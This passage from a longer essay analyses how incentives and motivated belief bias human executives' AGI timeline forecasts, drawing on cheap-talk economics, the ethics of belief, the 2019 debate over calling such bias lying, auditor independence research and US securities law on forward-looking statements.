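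Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that nobody can check and that don't directly affect the speaker's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), teaching notes from MIT, gives a simple version. The truth is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener chooses an action, also a number, and loses the square of the distance between the action and the truth. The speaker wants the action to be higher than the truth, here by 0.05. Both know everything about this setup except the truth itself, which the listener doesn't know.

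The speaker can't credibly give an exact number. If the listener took his number literally, he would add 0.05 to the truth, and if she subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, he would add 0.10. But a rough category can be credible, because exaggerating would then mean moving up a whole category, which may raise her estimate more than he wants.

When she hears a category, the listener does best by acting on its midpoint. For two neighbouring categories to hold up, a speaker whose truth lies exactly on the boundary must be indifferent between them. His favourite action is 0.05 above the boundary, so that point must be halfway between the two midpoints. The lower midpoint is half the lower category's width below the boundary, and the upper midpoint is half the upper category's width above it. The point halfway between them is therefore a quarter of the difference in widths above the boundary, which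 gives:

**upper width = lower width + 4 × 0.05 = lower width + 0.2**

Each category must be 0.2 wider than the one below. With three categories, the widths are *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.133 and the cut-offs are at 0.133 and 0.467. With four categories, 4*w* + 1.2 would have to equal 1, which would make *w* negative. The speaker can therefore send at most three distinct messages, roughly "low", "middle" and "high".

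The listener remains unsure where the truth lies within a category. For a category of width *w*, the variance (the average squared error) is *w*² ÷ 12. Weighting each category by how often it comes up gives:

**remaining variance = (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.016**

The listener's error therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.29 if the speaker had said nothing. If the speaker is instead honest but her belief is always 0.05 too high, she reports the truth plus 0.05, the listener subtracts 0.05, and no error remains. The same slant in the first speaker's motives leaves a typical error more than twice the size of the slant.

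Suppose AGI is at most 20 years away. An executive who wants investors to act as if it were just one year nearer can tell them only whether it is less than 10.7 years away, between 10.7 and 17.3, or further off. If he wants to move them by five years or more, even two categories won't work, because the one for nearer dates would have to be at least 20 years wider than the other, and the whole range is only 20 years. Investors should then ignore his forecast and keep the view they had before, because adding five years to the forecast would not make it informative.

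The speaker doesn't gain from any of this, because the listener allows for his motive and is right on average. Wolitzky shows that both speaker and listener would prefer more precise communication. Outside the model, exaggeration can benefit the speaker because some listeners don't correct for it. Small investors, for example, apparently didn't correct for exaggeration by stock analysts.

The model also underestimates how much people communicate. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which speakers revealed more than the model predicts and listeners relied on them more. A dislike of lying may explain part of this. A real executive with Lang's incentives might therefore give investors some useful information, but they would have trouble working out how much.

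### When honest bias hides the evidence

The honest speaker in that comparison was unusually easy to correct for, because her belief was always wrong by the same amount. Bell's errors come from reading selectively, so their size depends on how much bad news there was to skip.

Suppose again that she starts at even odds on AGI arriving within three years, and that each good signal should double the odds and each bad one halve them. This time she ignores half the bad signals. After four good and four bad signals, the evidence supports 50%, but she counts only two of the bad ones, so she gets odds of 4 to 1 and reports 80%. After two good signals and no bad ones, she also reports 80%, which is what the evidence supports.

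| Good signals | Bad signals | Bad signals she counts | Her forecast | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 80% | 33% |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 20% |

Investors who hear only "80%" can't tell which row applies, even if they know exactly how she reads the news. The right correction could be zero or 60 percentage points.

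They can recover much of the lost information by asking Bell what her forecast rests on. If she says "four encouraging results and two failures", they can double the failures and get 50%. If she says "two encouraging results and no failures", they can leave her forecast alone. Doubling is exact only if she drops every second piece of bad news, and gives a rough estimate if she drops it at random. This method doesn't work with Lang, who would make up the counts.

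An honest forecaster can also be completely uninformative. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, gives a formula for what someone should conclude from apparently good news if she knows that she tends to explain bad news away. Listeners can use it too:

**chance the news was really good = *q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d*)**

Here *q* is the chance that the news is good before Bell speaks, and *d* is the share of bad news that she turns into good. If *q* is 50% and she turns half the bad news into good, there is a 67% chance that the news was good when she is enthusiastic. If she turns all of it into good, the chance is still 50%, the same as before she spoke. Investors should then ignore her as completely as they would ignore Lang, even though she is sincere.

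Sincere bias can also change over time. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who misread new information as support for what they already think, and finds that they can become almost certain of something false. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) shows that two people who interpret ambiguous results before updating on them can end up further apart after seeing the same results. If Bell does this, her slant depends partly on what she happened to read first. It may also grow as ambiguous results pile up, so a correction that was right last year could be too small now.

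A forecaster may be honest about her forecast but hide some of her evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) study an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person she advises but starts with a different opinion. She can't fake evidence, but she hides any that contradicts her opinion because she expects the listener to overreact to it. Bell might leave a failed test out of a presentation for this reason, sincerely thinking that she is saving investors from a mistake. A sensible listener therefore adjusts away from such an adviser's opinion whenever she presents no evidence.

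Che and Kartik nevertheless find that a listener does best with an adviser who disagrees at least a little, because that adviser will work harder to find evidence. She thinks the listener is wrong and expects the evidence to show it, while an adviser who merely wants a different decision has no such expectation. By the same logic, Bell should be happy to pay for an independent test of her company's progress. Lang has much less reason to, because he expects the test to support a forecast of ten years.

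### What happens when the incentives change

Sincerity matters most when a forecaster's circumstances change. If a change makes Lang honest, his forecast moves from three years to ten, and investors who keep adding five will get 15. If the same change happens to Bell, her forecast stays at three, and investors still need to add five. The executive who believes five and says three, when the evidence supports eight, falls between Lang and Bell. If he becomes honest, his forecast moves to five, and investors still need to add three.

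A change of audience can have this effect. Imagine that Lang wants investors to think AGI is one year nearer than it is, and legislators to think it is one year further away. He has a reason to mislead each group in private. But if both hear the same statement and respond in the same way, any exaggeration that moves one group towards the belief he wants it to hold moves the other group away from the belief he wants it to hold. With squared losses and equal concern for both groups, his best outcome is for everyone to act on the truth. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the cheap-talk model to several listeners. Investors who suspect lying can therefore apply a smaller discount to what an executive tells a mixed audience, provided he has reasons to mislead its members in opposite directions. Bell's forecast needs the same correction whatever the audience.

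Penalties also affect the two executives differently. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) adds a deterrent to lying to the cheap-talk model, such as a fine, the effort of faking figures or a guilty conscience. When the deterrent is very strong, speakers come close to telling the truth. When it is very weak, they exaggerate greatly and many of them make the same claim. However strong it is, speakers near the top of the scale cluster on the highest claims, so the most extreme forecasts are the hardest to correct.

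Even small penalties may make reports more informative. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models a speaker who is penalized for departing from a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, one of several possible outcomes is that investors can work out almost everything the analyst knows. This happens because her exaggerations become so large that they spread the reports far apart, and the quirks of her valuation model hardly matter. If the penalty is exactly zero, her reports convey only rough categories. The result is theoretical and assumes that investors understand exactly how the analyst exaggerates.

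Bell isn't lying, so a penalty for lying doesn't threaten her, and a penalty for being wrong won't worry her much either, since she expects to be right. Bénabou cites an experiment by Mayraz in which people took the role of buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions leaned towards the price that would make them money, even though they were paid for accuracy. He also cites a study by Choi and Lou, which found that fund managers traded more boldly after a good year, as if they had learned that they were skilled, but didn't become more cautious after a bad one. This overconfidence hurt their later returns.

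Higher stakes could still make Bell more careful, but only if they apply while she is deciding what to read and she thinks she might be wrong.

Bets have similar limits. A large enough bet might make Lang give his real estimate, but Bell would accept the bet and lose. According to Bénabou, Enron's employees had an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any point. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until its last day. Some may have kept their stock through inertia, but few people leave their savings in a company they expect to fail. Investors who saw those holdings could reasonably have stopped worrying that the staff were lying, but would have been badly wrong to treat the staff's optimism as accurate.

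Cross-examination works on Lang because he has an estimate to hide. It is most effective when he can withhold documents but can't forge them. In models of this kind, speakers with the most favourable evidence show it, so listeners think worse of everyone who stays silent. Those with the next best evidence then have a reason to show theirs, and this continues until, as Kartik notes, speakers have disclosed everything.

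Bell will answer every question frankly, so asking whether she believes her forecast won't help. It would be better to ask questions that make her look at what she skipped. The business students who wrote down the weaknesses in their own legal case ended up much closer to the other side.

Questioners can also separate the parts of a sincere forecaster's prediction that her wishes have distorted from the parts they haven't. According to Bénabou's account of findings by Foote and colleagues, analysts at banks that issued mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis understood fairly well how the securities would perform if house prices fell, but thought a fall was very unlikely. An investor could have used their figures for a fall in prices almost unchanged and discounted only their estimate of how likely a fall was. This would be risky with a liar, who would slant whichever figure the investor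 relied on.

When Lang leaves his job and no longer has shares or a reputation to protect, investors can stop adding years to his forecasts. Bell will probably keep her slant after she leaves hers, as the Canadian financial advisers did.

### Ten insiders who agree

If ten employees of an AI company separately say that AGI is three years away, it is tempting to treat this as much stronger evidence than one employee saying so. That would be right if their errors were independent, because they would partly cancel out. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show how much of this benefit disappears when sources tend to make the same mistakes. In the simplest case, all the forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical):

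**equivalent number of independent forecasters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)**

With a correlation of 0.5, ten insiders are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or 1.8 independent ones. A thousand are worth just under two, and no number is ever worth more than two. One equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors would add more than another thousand insiders. (Outsiders can share errors too, as the superforecasters did when they all expected slower progress.)

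If investors knew exactly how much bias the insiders shared, they could subtract it. Asking more insiders does not remove the part of that bias the investors don't know.

Insiders might come to share a motivated belief in the way Bénabou models. Everyone on a joint project sees the same bad news, and each person can either accept it and stop work or explain it away and stay hopeful. If colleagues keep working on a project that will now do harm, they worsen everyone's prospects, which makes the truth more painful and denial more tempting. Someone who would otherwise have accepted the news may then join them in denying it. If colleagues' optimism is helpful even after bad news, their denial makes the truth less painful, so others have less reason to deny it.

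Managers' decisions affect their staff more than the reverse, so in Bénabou's model both realism and denial spread down from the top. If this happens in AI companies, polling ten employees may mostly measure what their chief executive believes. This is a theory, however, and Bénabou's company-level evidence for it is mainly case studies of disasters such as Enron and NASA's lost space shuttles.

Lying insiders could also agree with each other if they all gained from the same answer. But each would know that the public forecast was false, and any one of them could leak the real estimate after a quarrel or in court. The longer a large group goes without a leak, the less likely it is that they are all lying. The lack of leaks is not evidence against a shared sincere bias, because people who believe the forecast have no other estimate to leak. For investors, agreement among many people inside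 a company is therefore good evidence that those people are honest, but much weaker evidence that their forecast is right.

### When investors can't tell which kind of forecaster they have

Suppose investors hear a forecast of "three years" and think the speaker is equally likely to be someone like Bell or someone like Lang. If he is sincere and his forecasts are known to run five years too short, they should expect eight years, with a standard deviation of two. If he is lying and would have said three whatever he knew, they have learned nothing and should return to their earlier estimate of, say, 12 years with a standard deviation of five.

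Their new central estimate is ten, the average of eight and 12. Their uncertainty has two sources. One is the uncertainty they would have in each case, and the other is not knowing which case they are in:

**variance = (2² + 5²) ÷ 2 + 2² = 18.5**

The last 2² is included because each possible answer, 8 or 12, is 2 years from the average. The standard deviation is about 4.3 years, more than double what it would be if investors knew the forecaster was sincere. Investors who moved their estimate to 10 but kept the narrow range of 2 years would be far too confident. The same would be true if they knew the forecaster was sincere but didn't know how slanted she was.

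Doubt about sincerity also hurts honest forecasters. Kartik points out that listeners who expect exaggeration discount even the plain truth. If an executive sincerely forecasts eight years, investors may adjust that to ten or twelve. She can exaggerate too, so that they arrive at eight after discounting, or she can offer evidence they can check.

Investors should also react less to changes in the forecast. Suppose the executive who said three years says two a few months later. A sincere executive with a constant bias has seen evidence that justifies shortening the forecast by a year, but a lying one may only have started another round of fundraising. If investors still think sincerity and lying are equally likely, they should bring their own estimate forward by six months.

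## Is a forecaster to blame for a belief that incentives produced?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old, rather poorly built ship that had often needed repairs. The owner had heard doubts about its safety that troubled him, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminded himself that the ship had survived many voyages and storms, trusted Providence to look after the families on board, and dismissed his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship left, he sincerely believed it was safe. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance money.

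Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity was no excuse, because his evidence gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was safe. He had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them.

Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrived safely. He thought the owner would be just as guilty, because the wrong lay in how the owner came to his belief. On this view, Bell is no less to blame if AGI arrives in three years than if it takes twenty.

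Another of Clifford's examples is closer to forecasting, because the harm came from what people said. On an island, a group of agitators publicly accused prominent citizens of spreading their religion by unfair means, even by stealing children. A commission found that the accused were innocent and that the agitators could easily have learned this if they had looked. Although the agitators had sincerely believed their accusations, their neighbours stopped regarding them as honourable.

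Clifford considered the objection that only the actions were wrong. A shipowner who is certain his ship is sound can still have it inspected, and an agitator can check both sides before he publishes. Clifford agreed that they had a duty to check but doubted that they could do it well. Someone who holds a strong belief, or just wants to hold it, can't investigate as fairly as someone who is really in doubt. The experiments on litigants and debaters support him. If Bell commissioned a review of her timeline, she would probably choose reviewers she found sensible, and those would be the ones who agreed with her.

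Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, because careless believers become credulous and encourage others to deceive them. That is much stricter than the shipowner's case requires, and it seems to forbid anyone from having an opinion about when AGI will arrive. But Clifford also said that people must often act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. His rule would therefore let Bell start a company as a gamble on AGI arriving within three years, as long as she told investors that she put the chance at 20%.

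### A shipowner who never doubted

Clifford made his case easier by giving the shipowner doubts and saying that he had "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his belief. Bell had no doubts to suppress. Papers about failures bored her, and it never occurred to her that this boredom served her interests.

People generally blame someone only for what that person can control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that philosophers who think people deceive themselves intentionally can easily hold them responsible. Responsibility is harder to establish on accounts like Mele's, where a desire biases someone's thinking without any plan to deceive.

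The philosopher Neil Levy argued that if accounts like Mele's are right, self-deception is usually just a mistake, and people are no more to blame for it than for other intellectual errors. As DeWeese-Boyd (2007) explains in *Taking Care*, Levy thinks people are to blame only if they recognise that the subject is important and have some doubt about the belief. He reasons that people take special care over a belief only when they think it matters and might be wrong. Someone who has successfully deceived herself no longer has the doubt that would prompt her to check.

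DeWeese-Boyd tests these conditions on a "doubtless" shipowner, who knows his ship's age and repair history and badly wants to avoid the cost of an overhaul, but never wonders whether the ship is safe. Under Levy's conditions, he is not to blame. That is hard to accept, because it means a shipowner can escape blame by caring too little about his passengers to worry.

DeWeese-Boyd argues that the shipowner who had no doubts still had enough control to be responsible. Levy himself uses a test of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, a person has control if, through the same process that led to his action, he can recognise good reasons to act differently and would act on them in at least one possible situation. The shipowner passes, since he would have looked harder if he had thought that a wreck would ruin him. Bell also passes, since she keeps an accurate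 view of her bank balance and so can evidently face bad news.

This test is lenient, though. It shows that Bell could have been careful under different incentives, whereas critics want to blame her for what she did under the ones she had. DeWeese-Boyd offers a more useful comparison, with people who have the same motive but have learned to guard against it. If other founders who need money just as badly manage to read the discouraging papers, Bell can't say her position made reading them impossible.

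He also argues that people can have a reason to check a belief they don't doubt. A teacher who is certain that she entered her students' grades correctly may still check them, because mistakes matter. The same is true of a founder. Suppose Bell is 95% sure that she has read the evidence fairly, and that an outside review would catch half of any serious errors. If a serious error would cost investors $100 million, the review saves them an average of 5% × 50% × $100 million, or $2.5 million. She should pay $50,000 for it even though she feels no real doubt.

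Bell's "three years" is a median, so she already admits an even chance that AGI will take longer. But doubting the date is different from doubting whether she has read the evidence fairly, and DeWeese-Boyd notes that Levy doesn't always make clear which kind of doubt he means. A forecaster can be very unsure of the date without doubting her own fairness at all. She might give a wide range of dates, and feel modest about it, while the whole range is biased towards the answer she wants.

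DeWeese-Boyd concludes that self-deception is blameworthy when it helps someone do wrong, and that the degree of blame depends on how serious the wrong is and how much effort it would have taken to avoid. He compares the shipowner who had no doubts to a negligent person who should have taken precautions but didn't think to. Clifford's original shipowner is more to blame, because he suspected the danger and avoided thinking about it.

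### What Bell should have known

Nelkin (2012), in *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, asks when a self-deceived person "should have known". If someone has secretly wired my light switch to dynamite in a neighbour's kitchen and I flip it, I am not to blame for the explosion, because I had no way of knowing. A man who tells an offensive joke may also not know that it will hurt his audience, but people blame him because he ought to have realised. Nelkin thinks some self-deceivers are to blame for the same reason.

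Nelkin argues that the comparison works best when the person wants to hold the belief she ends up with. Desires can bias people so indirectly that nobody could be expected to watch for it. In a case Nelkin takes from Mele, a wish for closer relationships leads someone to believe that his spouse is having an affair. But someone who wants to believe something and then finds that she does believe it can see the connection without psychological training. Bell's case is of this simpler kind. She needs to convince investors that AGI will arrive in three years and would find it a relief to believe this herself, as she now does.

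Nelkin also judges the whole person instead of the mental process behind the error. Bell's habit of getting bored by failures may be automatic, but she could still have compensated for it by asking her least excited engineers for their views. How much blame she deserves depends on the stakes and how hard the error was to avoid. The stakes here are large, and talking to a few engineers would have taken little effort.

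However, neither warnings nor long practice cured the bias in the experiments on litigants and debaters. It would be unfair to blame Bell for failing to notice a bias that almost nobody notices in herself. But the business students didn't need unusual self-knowledge to write down the weaknesses in their own case. It would therefore be reasonable to judge Bell by the precautions she took, rather than by whether her belief was free of bias.

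Sometimes a forecaster is to blame for a sincere belief because of an earlier choice. Nelkin describes "tracing" accounts, on which a person is responsible for a belief now because she once saw the risk of bias, could have guarded against it, and chose not to. These accounts fit the executive who told his assistant to stop forwarding pessimistic papers and then forgot the instruction. He is as sincere as Bell by the time he speaks to investors, but he knew what he was doing when he gave the order. Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, argues that deliberately keeping oneself uninformed is a different psychological condition from self-deception. If so, the executive began in willful ignorance and may have ended up in self-deception.

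Galeotti goes further than Nelkin in *Responsibility of Self-Deceivers*, arguing that people can be responsible for self-deception even though they can't control it while it is happening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argues that they fall below a standard that applied to them, and feel ashamed when they later recognise this. The shame is weak evidence of guilt, since drivers also feel terrible about accidents they couldn't have prevented. Her practical advice is more convincing. People can't stop self-deception by willpower once it begins, but they can commit themselves beforehand. In January, for example, Bell could write down which results would make her lengthen her timeline, and ask a colleague to hold her to the list.

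A founder who has her job because of selection may not be to blame for her forecast, since she formed it honestly before she had anything to gain from it. An investor who averages only founders' forecasts and treats the result as the view of engineers in general is responsible for that mistake.

A forecaster who is to blame for her belief may not be to blame for everything that follows from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats this as a separate debate, about whether people must foresee the consequences of what they do to be blamed for them. Nelkin suggests that blame should depend on the risks a person could reasonably have expected. Bell could foresee that investors would lose money if she was wrong, but she might not have foreseen that a student would abandon a medical degree because of something she said in a podcast.

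### The argument over the word "lie"

In 2019, writers on AI risk had a version of this dispute about timelines. Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued in her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that funding and status push people towards short timelines, whether or not anyone knowingly lies. When readers objected to the word "scam", she replied that she didn't know how conscious the financier Bernie Madoff was of lying, but she did know that he ran a pyramid scheme.

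Her point about incentives is sound, and the experiments on debaters support it. The comparison with Madoff is weaker. An accountant can identify a scheme like his without knowing what its founder believed, because the books show that it pays old investors with new investors' money. But a company that raises money on an honest three-year AGI forecast would have the same accounts as one that raises it on a dishonest forecast.

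Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Against Lie Inflation* that "lie" should mean a statement the speaker knows to be false. If the word also covers unconscious bias, he argued, it applies to nearly everyone and no longer conveys any information. People would apply it unfairly, calling their opponents liars and excusing the same fault in their friends. They would also find it harder to correct each other. Alexander said he would listen to someone who suggested that he might be biased, but would get angry and defensive if the same person called him a liar.

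Zack Davis, another writer in the same circle, answered with *Maybe Lying Doesn't Exist*. He agreed that a word for lying must leave some things out, and he preferred words like "motivated" or "misleading" when intent was hard to establish. But he rejected the argument from anger, because whether someone has lied is a question of fact and the accused person's feelings don't change the answer. Alexander replied that people invent definitions, much as they design programming languages, and can sensibly choose the ones that cause less trouble.

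Alexander and Davis were partly answering different questions. People can choose what "lie" will mean by looking at the consequences, as Alexander said. Once they have chosen, whether Lang or Bell has lied is a matter of fact, as Davis said. Neither argument is a reason to use the same word for both executives.

Davis also pointed out that people can abuse a narrow definition as easily as a broad one. If everyone knows that lying is very bad, liars have a reason to call what they do something milder. He quoted a man whose former colleagues routinely told customers that a product already had features it lacked. The man suspected they had persuaded themselves this wasn't lying. Lang would benefit in the same way if investors got used to calling every wrong forecast optimism.

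Davis's more speculative argument was that the ordinary idea of lying may rest on a mistake about psychology. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Roderick Long, who made up a word and defined it as "a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument". The monument is a stone obelisk, so anyone who uses the word accepts something false. "Lying" might have the same problem if its definition requires a conscious intent to deceive but most of the cases people have in mind are of someone saying convenient things without checking them. Davis didn't claim to have shown this. Alexander answered that guilty people who plead innocence are a common and important example of conscious lying. Blodget's emails are another example. Nobody has measured how often each kind occurs, but conscious lies are common enough to need a name.

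One of Davis's readers suggested a way to distinguish lying from bias. Suppose someone says he will arrive in ten minutes when the trip will take twenty. If he would immediately say "twenty" to a friend who asked him privately, with nothing at stake, the reader would call his original claim a lie, even if the speaker hadn't thought of it as one. If he would still say "ten", and would realize only after some reflection that he had left out the traffic, the reader would say he was biased but hadn't lied.

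This test separates Lang from Bell, and it also covers an intermediate case, a forecaster who avoids thinking about a number he could easily produce. Its drawback is that outsiders can rarely ask the question when nothing is at stake. The reader thought Taylor had meant to accuse AI forecasters of the biased kind of error, and that most of them were guilty of neither kind.

Raymond Arnold, writing about a separate disagreement, also held that rationalizing isn't lying, but he understood why people call it that. People pay attention when someone says "Carl lied" but shrug at "Carl is making a motivated error", because everybody makes motivated errors. Yet Carl's error may matter a lot if he is influential or has been making it for years.

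Arnold described a friend who was furious that a woman had "blatantly lied" and that nobody cared. Arnold thought she believed what she had said, and that a reasonable person could have believed it. His friend conceded this but carried on just as angrily. Arnold asked him to stop and consider what he had conceded, since it ought to change how he felt about the people who hadn't objected. Calling someone a liar implies that her friends should stop trusting anything she says, whereas if she has deceived herself about one subject, they may only need to be careful about that subject.

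### A story that fits any forecast

Alexander also objected that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or about the bias of Democrats or Republicans. Universities and think tanks, for instance, gain from saying that a new technology is dangerous, because people then come to them for advice. If a critic can always find an incentive behind a view, finding one is very weak evidence that the view is biased.

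Suppose a critic can tell a plausible story about incentives for 95% of biased views and 90% of unbiased ones. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a view is biased should then become only 51% confident after hearing such a story, since 95 ÷ (95 + 90) is about 0.51.

Taylor replied that she could not have made an equally good case for the other side without lying. She said that courts also hear both sides, and some cases turn out to be stronger than others. That is a fair answer in principle, but other readers easily sketched the opposite case. One wrote that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers, many of whom remembered earlier periods when excitement collapsed and they lost their funding. The same reader listed prominent researchers who had said that AGI was far off, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

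Pressures ran in both directions, and Taylor's essay didn't measure which was stronger. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. That could at least have produced evidence for either direction, though it would have revealed more about reporting bias than about belief.

Taylor had also acknowledged that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. Her accusation therefore depended heavily on her own reading of the evidence. A critic who says a forecast is too short needs an independent estimate of the right length, and can't derive one from the forecaster's incentives.

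In 2025 one of the essay's early commenters returned to it and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter said the "boosters" of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI, but still thought the boosters had made bad arguments and that "AGI" might have been the wrong word for what they saw coming. The commenter therefore conceded that the boosters' forecasts were right in direction, but not that any particular date was right.

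Whether a forecaster behaved well is a separate question from whether anyone should believe her. Clifford would say that if the boosters believed what suited them, they are to blame even though they were right. But a reader who had dismissed their forecasts because of their incentives would have been badly misled about AI.

### Punish, correct or redesign

The positions in this argument suggest different responses to Bell. Davis's position suggests blaming her. He argued that motivated reasoning differs from an honest mistake because it responds to incentives, and blame is an incentive. If people can escape criticism by staying ignorant, more of them will do so. Alexander's position suggests telling her that she may be biased, in terms she will listen to. Taylor's emphasis on money and status suggests changing those pressures. Arnold would take the error seriously without treating her as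 a liar, and he thought it unfair to single out one person for an error everyone is making.

The best-developed argument for changing the pressures comes from research on auditors, the accountants who check companies' books. After a series of American accounting scandals, Congress toughened the penalties for fraud in 2002. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that year that this would do little, because bad audits came mainly from unconscious bias rather than corruption. They thought most auditors gave too little weight to facts that would upset a client, without realizing it. The threat of prison can't deter bias in an auditor who thinks her work is honest. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called this process "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals who are often unaware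 of it.

*Harvard Professor* (2002), a news report about Bazerman's research, describes an experiment with full-time auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. They judged a hypothetical company's questionable accounting proposals, and were much more likely to approve them if the researchers had told them that the company was their client. A hypothetical company couldn't pay them, so they had little reason to misreport deliberately. But the report doesn't describe any test of penalties, so the idea that penalties would fail is an inference from the finding that the bias is unconscious.

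The inference may go too far. DeWeese-Boyd argued that people become more careful when they expect a mistake to have worse consequences for them. Some evidence also comes from the period after 2002, when the new law created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Emory Business quotes Kadous, a former accountant who studies the profession, as saying that regulators and inspections had made the profession examine itself more honestly. The article credits the law with better audits and says that partners now have to answer for deficiencies, although unconscious bias remains a pressing problem.

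The two views are compatible if the penalty is for skipping a required step. An auditor who doesn't know whether she is biased still knows whether she checked the inventory, and an inspector can find out without guessing at what she believed. Similarly, investors could require Bell to record the strongest evidence against her timeline, and hold her responsible if she doesn't. A penalty for dishonesty would still be needed for Lang, who could meet that requirement insincerely.

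In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. According to Martin's summary, their 2002 article with Moore proposes fixed contracts with fees set at the start, under which clients could neither dismiss auditors early nor rehire them afterwards. Accounting firms would give up consulting and tax work, and auditors would have to wait at least five years before taking a job with a client. But the article also recommends teaching auditors about unconscious bias.

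Some of this would carry over to AI. A government that wants a timeline could pay outside forecasters a fixed fee, on a contract it can't cancel if it dislikes the answer, and bar them from joining an AI company for some years afterwards. This would weaken their incentive to please, though they might still share opinions they held before they were hired.

The same reforms can't make Bell independent. An auditor's job is to be impartial, and removing a conflict of interest helps her do it. Bell's job is to raise money and build the thing she makes forecasts about, so she will have a stake in the answer for as long as she runs the company. But investors can stop relying on her as their only source of forecasts. Clifford's emigrants needed an inspector whom the shipowner didn't pay and who could keep the ship in port whatever the owner believed.

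## When does the law excuse a forecast that its maker believed?

Suppose investors buy shares because Lang or Bell told them to expect AGI within three years, and the shares collapse when it doesn't arrive. Under American securities law, whether the investors can recover their losses often depends on what the executive believed. Lang is usually more likely to be held liable than Bell. But well-drafted warnings can sometimes protect Lang, and Bell's company may have to pay for a forecast she sincerely believed.

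### A safe harbour for predictions

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995, after companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast failed and that this discouraged them from publishing forecasts. The Act created a "safe harbour", a set of conditions under which investors can't win damages over a forward-looking statement. The U.S. Code defines these statements to include projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans for the company's products, and the assumptions behind them. An AGI timeline would probably qualify if the company planned to build AGI itself or based its revenue forecast on the date, but a chief executive's guess about when a rival will build it might not.

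A company can use the safe harbour in two main ways. The cautionary-language route requires it to identify the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ from the forecast. The actual-knowledge route requires no warning, and investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

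The actual-knowledge route protects Bell, who believes her forecast. It may also protect Lang if investors can't prove what he knew. FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes a 1999 case against the credit-card company Advanta, in which a federal appeals court required specific allegations that the speaker knew the statements were false. Shareholders usually have to make those allegations without the company's internal documents, because the 1995 Act generally blocks access to them while a judge considers whether to dismiss the case. New York's attorney general, by contrast, could obtain Merrill Lynch's emails before suing anyone.

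If the statement comes from a company, investors must prove that an executive officer made or approved it while knowing it was false. Proving that the company's engineers knew is not enough. This would be a serious obstacle in a case like ExxonMobil's, where the scientists made the forecasts and the chief executive publicly dismissed such forecasts.

The cautionary-language route can protect even a speaker who lies. The statute joins the two routes with "or", so many courts and commentators conclude that a speaker who gives adequate warnings is protected whatever he knew. On that reading, Lang could privately expect ten years, tell shareholders "three years", list the reasons it might take longer, and still defeat their lawsuit. Other commentators think courts should consider what the speaker knew when deciding whether the warnings were meaningful. The SEC has urged courts to consider at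 least what a company knew about past events. Investors learn little from a warning that training runs "may" disappoint if the last two have already failed.

On a call with investors, an executive can also give the warning aloud by saying that his forecast is forward-looking and that actual results might differ materially, then referring listeners to an easily available document with the details. If he names a date on a podcast without doing this, he has to rely on the actual-knowledge route. The safe-harbour provision doesn't require him to update the forecast later.

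The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't protect anyone from the SEC or a prosecutor. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so a start-up pitching to venture capitalists lacks this protection. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, as does the parallel provision for the Securities Act.

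That exclusion matters now because AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes one such filing. However good the filing's warnings are, they can't bring the IPO within the statutory safe harbour, but they might still help under "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), both public and private companies can use this doctrine, but they generally need adequate warnings and no intent to deceive. Warnings could therefore protect Bell under the doctrine, but not Lang.

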